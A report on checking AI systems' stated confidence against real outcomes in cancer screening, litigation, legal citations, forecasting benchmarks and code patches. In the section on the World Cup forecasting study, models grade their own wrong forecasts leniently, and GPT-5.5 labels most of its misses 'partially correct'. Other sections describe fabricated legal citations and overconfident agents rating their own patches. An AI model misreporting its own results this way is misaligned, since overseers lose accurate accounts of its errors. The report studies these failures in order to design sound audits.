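MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested this in live use. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, with the software's help in finding suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

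Under the trial's plan, AI was acceptable if it did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI met that standard, but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The trial tested radiologists working with the software, so it provides little evidence about how often the software would be wrong if it cleared women by itself.

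Sensitivity, here the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of that gain came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer appearing afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives detection rates for the trial's first 80,033 women of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Screening with AI therefore found one more cancer per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Some of the additional cancers would probably have surfaced after the trial's follow-up ended, and finding those early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, but they raise sensitivity just as much. Longer follow-up would help distinguish the two.

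An interval cancer can also appear or grow quickly after a mammogram, so it does not prove that anyone misread the scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined 119 mammograms from women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 31% and nothing abnormal in the other 69%. Counting every interval cancer as an error would therefore greatly overstate how many a careful reader could have caught.

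When reviewers look again at a scan, they should also check whether the software marked the cancer in the right place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers from screening with a three-dimensional form of mammography. An AI model marked the correct site in 16 of them and the wrong site in 11. Counting raised scores alone would have credited the model with all 27, although its marks in those 11 would have directed a radiologist to healthy tissue.

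Researchers can also use interval cancers to test whether a new version of a model is better at finding what people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of an approved mammography system on past scans. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, but to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A test limited to cancers that radiologists were already finding would have made the update look like a clear advance.

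## Courts: verdicts, settlements and reopened cases

A court ruling can serve as ground truth for an AI system's legal claims, but it is a much better test of some claims than others. Suppose a warehouse worker sues an employer over a forklift accident. An AI legal adviser tells the worker's lawyer, with 95% confidence in each claim, that the worker will win, that state law allows two years to sue, and that the forklift's brakes failed. Eighteen months later, the jury finds for the worker.

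The verdict directly settles only the first claim, a prediction of the verdict. An appeal court could still reverse it, so the claim record should state which ruling counts. The second claim, about what the law says, stays open unless the employer argued that the worker had sued too late. Even if the judge ruled on the deadline, another court might read the law differently.

The third claim is about what happened, and the verdict is only weak evidence for it. Jurors in a civil case only need to find the worker's account more likely than not, which is far short of 95%. They may also have blamed the employer for poor training without deciding anything about the brakes. A criminal conviction requires stronger proof, so an acquittal may mean only that the prosecution failed to provide it.

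### How well lawyers predict their own cases

Lawyers' forecasts offer a human baseline for the first kind of claim. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked US lawyers to choose a case due for trial within six to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the probability of achieving at least that. The researchers phoned after the trial date and compared forecasts with outcomes for 481 lawyers.

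On average the lawyers were 64% confident, and 57% of them met their goals. The gap was wider at both ends of the scale.

| Stated confidence | Lawyers | How the results compared |
|---|---|---|
| 0–45% | 65 | Underconfident: 27% confident on average, but 48% met their goal |
| 46–55% | 97 | No clear difference |
| 56–65% | 65 | No clear difference |
| 66–75% | 119 | Overconfident |
| 76–85% | 80 | Overconfident |
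| 86–100% | 55 | Most overconfident: about 70% met their goal |

The last figure comes from *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, a summary by UC Irvine, the university of one of the researchers. The group had only 55 lawyers, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 57% to 81%, but even 81% is below the confidence they stated. These lawyers did succeed more often than the least confident group, so their confidence was somewhat informative.

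Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as newer ones. Asking lawyers to list reasons they might fail before giving a probability didn't reduce their overconfidence, and 18 of them declined to name any.

The follow-up calls showed why someone has to write the claim down. The researchers did not remind the lawyers of their original goals, and 66% said they had met them, but only 57% had met the goals as written. An auditor who relied on the lawyers' memories would have concluded that they were slightly underconfident.

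Asking about a minimum goal also let the researchers score cases that never reached a verdict. Of the cases, 31% went to trial, 59% settled and 10% ended in another way, such as a dismissal. But 859 lawyers had answered the first survey, and the researchers had to drop 331 of their cases because the courts had postponed the trials beyond the end of the study. If those cases were harder to predict than the rest, the study may understate how overconfident lawyers are.

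Another way to check legal judgment is to compare a rejected settlement offer with what the court later awarded. *More Than a Feelin'* (Knutson, Greene and Gordon, 2015) describes a study by Kiser, Asher and McShane of 2,054 California cases in which settlement talks had failed. Of the plaintiffs, 61% received less than the defendant had offered, losing $43,100 on average. Only 24% of defendants would have done better to settle, but their mistakes cost an average of $1,140,000. That comes to about $2.6 million lost by plaintiffs and $27 million by defendants per 100 cases. Counting only errors would make plaintiffs look worse, although defendants' errors cost about ten times as much in total.

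A trial result below the settlement offer does not prove that rejecting the offer was unreasonable. A plaintiff who turns down $100,000 for a 40% chance of $300,000 will end up with less 60% of the time but gain $20,000 on average, before legal costs. To tell a reasonable gamble from a bad forecast, an auditor needs the probability the lawyer had in mind, and court records don't contain it.

### Forecasting lawsuits with AI

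Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, used 102,721 civil cases from 12 US states to study how well a computer model can predict outcomes. A language model read each document in a case and extracted details such as the type of claim, the parties and the status of any motions. A separate statistical model used only what was on file at that point to estimate the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The researchers trained it on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest, which contained about 140,000 documents.

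The outcome the model rated most likely was correct for 61% of the documents, compared with 45% for always guessing a settlement. The outcomes of similar earlier cases were the strongest predictor, while the identities of the judge and law firms added little.

The model was much more accurate when it was confident. It was right 97% of the time when it put the chance of a plaintiff win above 90%, and 95% of the time when it put the chance of a loss that high. It made forecasts this confident for only about one document in twenty. In the middle of the probability range, it was right about half the time.

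The model's confident forecasts were therefore far more reliable than the lawyers', but the tasks were different. The lawyers predicted whether they would reach goals they had set themselves in cases heading for trial. The model forecast all kinds of lawsuits and could make confident forecasts about the routine ones, including those the defendant never contested.

The researchers also counted some settlements as losses for the plaintiff because court records list them only as dismissals. A 95% forecast of a loss would therefore count as right even if the company had paid the plaintiff to drop the suit. The 140,000 documents come from 20,545 cases, so they are weaker evidence than 140,000 independent documents would be.

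Forecasts did not become more certain as a case went on. Cases that would last a long time were already harder to predict at the first filing, and later documents helped little. This is reason to suspect that the postponed trials missing from the lawyers' study were harder to predict than average.

### When to hand a case to a lawyer

Since only a few forecasts are this reliable, a legal AI system needs a rule for when to decide a case itself and when to pass it to a person. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, derives one from the costs. If the system is calibrated, it should decide only when

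chance of error ≤ cost of a lawyer's review ÷ cost of a wrong decision

If a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as a review, the system should decide only when it is at least 95% confident. If a wrong decision is 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99%.

Saka tested a system of this kind on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The system read the facts of each case and predicted whether the court had found at least one violation of the human rights convention. Saka used half of the cases to set confidence thresholds meant to keep errors below 5%, applied them to the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. On average, the system decided 14% of the cases itself, with 96.8% accuracy, and sent the rest to a lawyer. Its wrong decisions, which no lawyer would have reviewed, made up 0.5% of all cases.

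The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the court found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, and always predicting a violation would have been right just as often. The system was also unreliable in cases with no violation. Its error rate for those cases exceeded the 5% limit in 46% of the splits, because there were too few of them to set a dependable threshold. A court that used the system to turn away weak complaints would depend on its decisions in such cases.

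The system in this test scored each paragraph by the words it contained and did not use a language model. Saka tried Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of 200 cases, half of which had violations. The two models ranked the cases about as well as the word counts did, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85 compared with 0.84. Their expected calibration errors were 16 and 21 percentage points. When Saka combined the models' scores using formulas that assumed violations in 90% of cases, the calibration error rose to about 46 points because the actual rate in this set was 50%.

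The facts in these cases came from the court's own judgments. Lera and colleagues criticise this common practice because a lawyer would not have that text while the case was pending. So the test measures how well a system can sort decided cases, and a forecast made beforehand would probably be less accurate. Saka also works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company, and so has an interest in the result.

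### Why most disputes never reach a verdict

Trials are expensive and risky, so the two sides usually have a reason to settle. Estimates of how many settle depend on what researchers count. Knutson and colleagues quote a figure of 95% for civil disputes. Lera and colleagues cite an estimate of about two-thirds for two federal districts, and recorded settlements in 34% of the cases they studied. Many of their other cases also ended without a trial, for instance because the judge dismissed the suit or the defendant never responded.

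In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why the disputes that do reach trial are unusual. Suppose the plaintiff in a case would be awarded $100,000 for winning, and a trial would cost each side $15,000. A plaintiff who sees a 70% chance of winning expects to come away with $55,000 after costs and will refuse anything less. A defendant who puts that chance at 60% expects to lose $75,000 including costs and will pay up to that amount. Any settlement between $55,000 and $75,000 leaves both better off. If the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at only 35%, however, the most it will pay is $50,000, and the case goes to trial. In general, the two sides fail to settle when

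(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × award > combined cost of a trial

In this example, the two sides' estimates must differ by more than 30 percentage points. That rarely happens when the evidence is clear, because both sides can see who is likely to win. In a close case, a small disagreement about one witness can make the estimates differ widely. Close cases are therefore overrepresented among those that go to trial.

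The simplest version of the theory implies that plaintiffs should win about half of all trials. According to Lera and colleagues, studies of real win rates support selection but not a uniform 50%. Their own results fit the theory only in part. Settlements were most common at low to intermediate uncertainty, where they ended more than half of cases. The share fell to about a third among the most uncertain cases, as Priest and Klein would predict, but it also fell to about a quarter among the most predictable ones. Lera and colleagues suggest that in many clear cases the weaker side does not fight, so the court simply rules. Part of the pattern follows from how they measured uncertainty.

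Judging a sound AI legal adviser only by cases that go to trial can make it look bad. Suppose an adviser tells 1,000 clients that they each have a 95% chance of winning at trial, and 950 of them would in fact win. The adviser would be right in 98% of the 900 clear cases and 68% of the 100 close ones. If 2% of the clear cases and 30% of the close ones go to trial, there will be 48 verdicts, and the client will win about 38 of them. The adviser is perfectly calibrated across all 1,000 cases, but the verdicts make it appear to be right only 79% of the time.

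Uncontested cases distort the score in the other direction. If the auditor also counts 200 clear cases that the client won because the other side never responded, the adviser is right in 238 of 248 cases. Its score rises by 17 points to 96%, although the adviser has not changed.

A random audit can't show what verdict a settled case would have received, just as it can't show what jailed defendants would have done on bail. The adviser may also have caused the settlement, since a client who hears that defeat is 95% certain has good reason to accept an offer. It is better to choose claims that resolve however the case ends. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues did this with their minimum goals, and an AI adviser could forecast whether the client will receive at least $50,000. The auditor would need to see the settlement terms, which are often confidential, but the client's law firm would have them.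 Such a forecast can still influence the negotiations.

### Citations to cases that do not exist

Claims about what the law says are often easier to check, because court opinions are on record. If an AI system cites a case that does not exist, an opposing lawyer or a judge's clerk can find out by looking it up. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and their filing cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

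Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects such decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The database held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

That number is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings contain citations from an AI system. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. The database includes a case only if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and Charlotin learned of the decision. In most of these cases, the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to obtain. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered", but the database can't be used to test that view without the number of AI-assisted filings.

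Trends in the count are hard to interpret for the same reason. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. The count would also fall if lawyers checked their citations more carefully before filing, or if judges stopped mentioning an error that had become familiar. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found that the share of invented citations did not consistently fall from one GPT model to the next, which gives some reason to doubt his explanation.

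The count also doesn't show who makes the most mistakes. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of Charlotin's cases involve people representing themselves. A British collection that reached 100 entries in October is similar, with 64% from people or companies without a lawyer and 18% from lawyers. Lee (2026), who keeps the collection, warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that these figures don't show how often each group makes errors. People without lawyers might use AI more, or judges might check their filings more closely.

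Measuring the error rate would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) did something similar for scientific papers. It searched four large collections of papers for references that matched no known publication, and compared the rate with the rate before language models existed. People also make mistakes in references, so only the increase points to AI. Courts would need the same comparison, since Liu and colleagues' automated checker also found several citation errors in briefs written before language models.

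A citation to a real case can also be wrong. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that 933 of the 2,203 cases then in Charlotin's database involved a real authority that did not support the point at issue. These errors are harder to catch because someone has to read the opinion.

Demir tested whether AI models detect when the right authority is missing. Each of 5,314 questions contained a passage from a US court opinion that cited an earlier case, followed by several holdings (courts' legal conclusions). The models had to identify which holding the passage was citing. In 1,670 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better.

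The most cautious system was Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It picked a wrong holding in 30% of those questions, but it also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the questions that had one. For the strongest language model in the test, accepting an answer only when a second model agreed cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions and left the share of correct answers almost unchanged. But the share of questions sent to a person even though the correct holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

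### DNA tests on old convictions

The third kind of claim, about what happened, can take decades to resolve. In 1984 a man raped Jennifer Thompson, a student in North Carolina. She picked Ronald Cotton from a set of photographs and again from a line-up, and she was certain when she testified. Two juries convicted him. In 1995, after Cotton had spent more than ten years in prison, a DNA test showed that the attacker was Bobby Poole.

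DNA testing gave courts a way to check old verdicts against evidence that did not depend on anyone's memory or judgment. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied the first 250 people cleared by DNA testing in the United States, and reported in 2011 that eyewitnesses had wrongly identified 190 of them. He could read the eyewitness testimony from 161 of the trials. In 57% of those trials, witnesses acknowledged that they had been unsure when they first identified the defendant, though nearly all were certain by the trial. An auditor who relied only on the confidence they expressed in court would have missed their earlier doubt.

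Garrett's cases all ended in exoneration, so they can't show how often a confident witness is wrong. A 2002 study by Max Houck and Bruce Budowle comes closer to giving an error rate, in this case for FBI hair examiners. They looked at 80 hairs that examiners had matched to a person under a microscope and that the laboratory had also DNA tested. The DNA ruled out that person for nine of the hairs, or 11%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 20%. The true rate could be higher, because the test used a type of DNA that people share with their maternal relatives and could therefore miss some false matches.

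Most DNA exonerations begin when a prisoner asks for a test, so they are a form of selective checking. Prisoners who have given up, died or finished their sentences seldom ask, and in many cases the police have destroyed the evidence. Virginia was able to do something different because Mary Jane Burton, who examined blood and other body fluids for the state in the 1970s and 1980s, taped pieces of the swabs and cloth she had tested into her case files. In the early 2000s, tests on these scraps cleared three men who had asked for them.

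The governor, Mark Warner, then ordered a random audit. In 2004 the state began testing evidence from 31 old cases, whether or not the convicted person had complained, and the tests cleared two more men. Two cases in 31 is 6.5%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 21%, so the sample was too small to give a useful error rate. The result was still alarming enough for Warner to order tests on all the surviving evidence in late 2005.

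In 2012, researchers at the Urban Institute, a policy research organisation, analysed DNA test results from 634 sexual assault and homicide cases. In 5% of the cases, the tests showed that incriminating evidence had not come from the person convicted. Among sexual assault convictions alone, the tests ruled out the convicted person as the source and supported exoneration in 8% to 15%. The lower figure counts convictions with unclear test results as sound, and the higher one leaves them out. Earlier estimates had generally put the rate of wrongful conviction at 3% or less.

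An exclusion does not always prove innocence. The DNA may have come from a second attacker or from the victim's partner, so the researchers asked separately whether each result supported exoneration. The findings also come from one state and from a period when police could not yet use DNA to rule out a suspect before trial, so the rate for recent sexual assault convictions is probably lower. The Virginia files provide no estimate for crimes such as fraud, where offenders seldom leave biological evidence.

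## Forecasts: questions that resolve on a known date

Forecasting avoids most of the problems that make medical and legal claims hard to check. *FutureEval Spring Results*, a report on a tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus, gives a typical question from early 2026: would Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1? Each AI system answered with a probability, so nobody had to infer its confidence from its wording. Metaculus had fixed the date and the criteria beforehand. The question resolved (as a yes) regardless of the systems' answers, so the error count did not depend on who complained or which cases went to trial. Most such forecasts also reach too few people to change the event, whereas a trusted forecast of a bank run could help cause one.

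### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is a public test that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it. As Karger, Bastani and colleagues explained in *ForecastBench* (2025), it uses only questions that have no known answer when the forecasts come in. A round works like this:

1. The institute assembles 500 questions. Half are "market questions" from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where traders' bets set a price that serves as a probability. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia.
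2. Ten days before forecasts are due, the institute records the current price for each market question. Entrants in the main tournament can see it.
3. The systems submit their probabilities, and the institute begins resolving them after 14 days.
4. A new system joins the main ranking after 50 days, because rankings based on only a few resolved questions are unstable.

Systems that enter at different times answer different questions, so their scores need to be adjusted for difficulty. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recomputed the market scores from ForecastBench's public code and data. For each market question, ForecastBench takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market averaged 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. ForecastBench then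 adds the market's average across all questions, 0.0769 in August 2026, to get 0.0596.

The last step converts this to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Perfect forecasts score 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50. The superforecasters' score of 0.0596 converts to 75.6 on this scale. A system's overall score is the average of its market and dataset results.

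ForecastBench index scores from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of them had changed a forecast. The questions in the pool had become harder, which raised the average that ForecastBench adds back.

The square root also means the index is not strictly a proper scoring rule. On a single question, someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an index of 58 by saying so, but 70 by claiming certainty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged this after a reader raised it, and says the problem does not affect the rankings. The distortion is tiny in practice because ForecastBench takes the square root of an average over many questions.

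### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh the reasoning. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14% to 16%. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

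Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. The institute cautioned that the confidence intervals overlap, that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that its human forecasts date from 2024. It has to extrapolate from those forecasts to today's questions, which becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected mainly to the age of the human forecasts. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone in July 2024 and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had objected that the benchmark favours the humans, because it compares a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than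 any one member.

Another objection is that, with so many systems entered, one could pass the human score by chance. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* expected this to happen eventually. Dominus tested this by comparing 527 entries with the market price. On market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price in a test without the correction. Omitting the correction is fair for these two because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis.

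The most serious objection is that a system can score well by copying the market price in its prompt. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Dominus calculated how much such copying helps a system's score.

| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
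| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Most of the test models' apparent skill therefore came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it unchanged. Copying does not explain Cassi's score, because even the newer price from the day forecasts were due would have earned only 72.3. The superforecasters had also seen market prices.

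A new round with superforecasters, planned for autumn 2026, would settle the dispute over the 2024 forecasts, but the institute had published no results from it by early December. Metaculus already runs a comparison with fresh human forecasts. In its spring tournament, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions that the AI systems answered. The forecasters could discuss their answers, which Metaculus hid from the AI systems to prevent copying.

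Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI systems with the team of professionals by calculating 100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ professionals' probability) for the outcome that occurred. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team averaged −20.03, roughly equivalent to giving the actual outcome 65% when the professionals gave it 80%. By spring 2026 the score was −1.25, or about 79% against 80%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, far too small to distinguish from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. But the close team results against current human forecasters make it unlikely that ForecastBench found parity only because its baseline was old.

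### Four models at the World Cup

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four models to forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. About 24 hours before each match, the models searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could place a virtual bet of up to $100. The score after 90 minutes decided the outcome, so a match that went to penalties counted as a draw.

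The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes. Giving each outcome a one-in-three chance would score 0.667.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Top pick correct | Wrong picks it later called "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.469 | 68% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 66% | 49% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.471 | 68% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | 68% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 65% | 86% |

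No model beat the market's Brier score, but the differences were small, and Grok and Claude did very slightly better than the market on the log score. The four models predicted the same outcome in 92% of matches, and their probabilities closely followed the betting odds, so their 416 forecasts contain little more information than one model's 104.

All four models were underconfident, since their top picks won more often than the models had predicted. This may be due to the tournament itself, because teams that the market gave about a 62% chance won 78% of the time, and almost anyone who followed the odds would have looked underconfident. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which tested seven model versions on football matches, found no consistent overconfidence or underconfidence. The models' confidence was still informative, since their top picks were right 73% of the time in the highest confidence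 group and 50% in the lowest.

The bets would have been a poor guide to the models' confidence. Grok bet more when it was more confident, but Claude tended to bet less when it was more confident, because it put larger sums on unlikely results it considered underpriced. To infer an agent's confidence from its actions, an auditor needs to know what the agent stood to gain.

### Why a model should not grade its own forecasts

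After each match, Ding and colleagues told the models the final score and asked them to label their forecasts correct, partially correct or incorrect. GPT-5.5 labeled only 36% of its wrong picks incorrect and another 55% partially correct. Gemini labeled 86% of its wrong picks incorrect.

GPT-5.5 picked the wrong outcome in 33 of the 104 matches (32%) but labeled only about 12 of those picks as wrong. An auditor who relied on these labels would have put GPT-5.5's error rate at about 12% and Gemini's at about 30%, although the two models were wrong almost equally often.

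The models applied the label "partially correct" at very different rates to nearly identical forecasts, so the label depends more on the model than on the forecast. It is not an absurd label for a forecast that gave the eventual winner a 20% chance. A model would have more room for argument when judging its own diagnosis or legal advice than when checking a football score. The adjudicator should be someone else, or a program that applies the rule in the claim record.

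### What happens above 90%

The main results from ForecastBench and Metaculus average over all confidence levels, so they do not show how often a forecast of 95% comes true. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models from late 2025 on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, without access to a search engine. When the models stated more than 90% confidence, their error rates ranged from 15% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 32% (Qwen3-235B). Calibrated models would have been wrong less than 10% of the time.

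These error rates are rough because the paper's figures for this range do not all agree and, with 300 questions, each model made few forecasts above 90%. Newer systems that can search are probably better, but they can make other confident errors. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, developers repeatedly saw their systems mistake an open question for one that had already resolved and submit a near-certain forecast.

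Some developers guard against this by capping their systems' probabilities, as 38% of the prize winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament did. A cap can improve a system's score because the log score penalizes near-certain forecasts heavily when they are wrong. Saying 99.9% instead of 99% improves the score only if fewer than about one in 255 such forecasts is wrong.

A good record on forecasts made with over 90% confidence can also be easy to get. On ForecastBench, half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A system that repeats those prices will make many confident, correct forecasts without adding any information. A more useful check would count only confident forecasts on questions where the market was undecided. There are far fewer of these, and by the rule of three it would take about 300 without an error to support a claim of 99% accuracy.

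### How the answers leak into backtests

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often run *backtests*, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened and is supposed to use only earlier information. Backtests can make a system look far more accurate than it is, because it may have seen the outcomes in its training data or may find them through a search.

Telling a model to ignore an outcome it learned in training does not make its forecast a fair test. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore an outcome and models whose training data did not include it. It is safer to use only events from after the model's training data ends.

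A model's average score may not reveal that it remembers some outcomes. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested models without search on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The four Claude models did slightly worse on older questions, which their training data could have covered, than on newer ones. But heavily traded questions, which tend to concern prominent events, were harder than others only among the newer questions. This suggests that the models remembered some widely reported outcomes from the older group.

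Searches are harder to control, because a search engine may give the wrong date for a page or return one that someone has since updated. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, used four safeguards in a backtest of a forecasting agent:

- The search engine returned only pages dated before the forecast.
- A language model removed results that gave away the answer.
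- The data tools cut off every series at the forecast date.
- The system blocked the websites that would be used to resolve the questions.

A later audit put the remaining leakage at 1.5%. Murphy also measured how much full leakage would improve the agent's forecasts. With the market price but no later information, the agent had a Brier Index of 84.2 on market questions. When it could also search for later information, it reached 91.1, a drop of about two-thirds in its Brier score. A developer who didn't know about the leakage might attribute such an improvement to a better model.

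Murphy's best version beat the market price by 3.7 index points, while none of the four leading systems in the comparison beat it reliably. That is promising, but a backtest lets a developer try many designs on questions whose answers are available. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes an earlier system that narrowly beat a human crowd on 177 resolved questions, but an informal retest on other questions did not reproduce the result. Live rounds like those of ForecastBench provide stronger evidence because nobody knows the answers yet.

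### Questions that matter but do not resolve cleanly

Tournaments need questions that resolve soon and without dispute, which excludes much of what decision-makers want to know. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved within about five months. One of Murphy's questions asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent became more doubtful after finding that the site used fixed map images. That detail matters for the question but not for anyone planning around American policy. Good Judgment criticizes ForecastBench for questions such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It says its own clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, though it has a commercial interest in that distinction.

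A company that asks its own question also has no market price to start from. On market questions, Murphy's agent scored 77.1 with search but without the price, while the price alone scored 81.5. Parity on ForecastBench is therefore weaker evidence of parity on questions that no market covers.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI systems at least as good as top human forecasters on traditional questions, but thinks their performance on other kinds is unknown. A *conditional* question, for example, asks how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody will find out what would have happened if they had won. If they win, people will learn whether a crash followed, but still won't know whether the election changed the odds.

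Even carefully written questions sometimes can't be resolved. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament, or 9%. It is reasonable to leave annulled questions out of the score, but doing so can hide errors, just as leaving out untraced patients can in a hospital audit. The person who decides whether to annul a question should therefore not see the forecasts, and the number of annulled questions should be published with the score.

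## Software: what happens to code after it ships

Software developers keep a detailed history of their code, with the date and author of every change, so an auditor can look up what happened to a line an AI system wrote two years ago. This is far easier than tracing a patient or obtaining a confidential settlement, but the auditor will find it harder to tell from that history whether the AI was right.

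Suppose an online shop applies some discount codes twice, and an AI agent writes a patch that it is 95% confident will work. The agent submits it as a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can review. The shop's automated tests pass within ten minutes, and a developer *merges* the patch into the main version of the code. Three weeks later, customers paying in yen report wrong totals. An engineer can *revert* the patch, which restores the old code, or write a second patch that corrects the first. Either would suggest the agent was wrong, unless the yen problem existed before the patch.

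AI systems also judge whether a change is safe to release. Later events, such as an outage, can disprove a claim that the change is safe but never confirm it. When an AI system reports a vulnerability (a flaw that attackers could exploit), the code's maintainers usually decide whether it is real.

### How sure agents are of their own patches

Running tests is the quickest way to check a judgment about code. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of problems from real software projects. The tasks involve an average of 107 changed lines across four files. A patch succeeded if it passed the task's tests, whose results the models could not see.

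At several points, a second copy of the same model estimated the agent's chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the code but not run it. Partway through, it could read the steps the agent had taken so far, and at the end it could read the finished patch. In a final variant, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Patches that passed | Estimate before the work | Three-quarters through | Finished patch | Finished patch, after looking for bugs |
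|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Stronger models have since replaced all three, so the gaps may be different for current agents.

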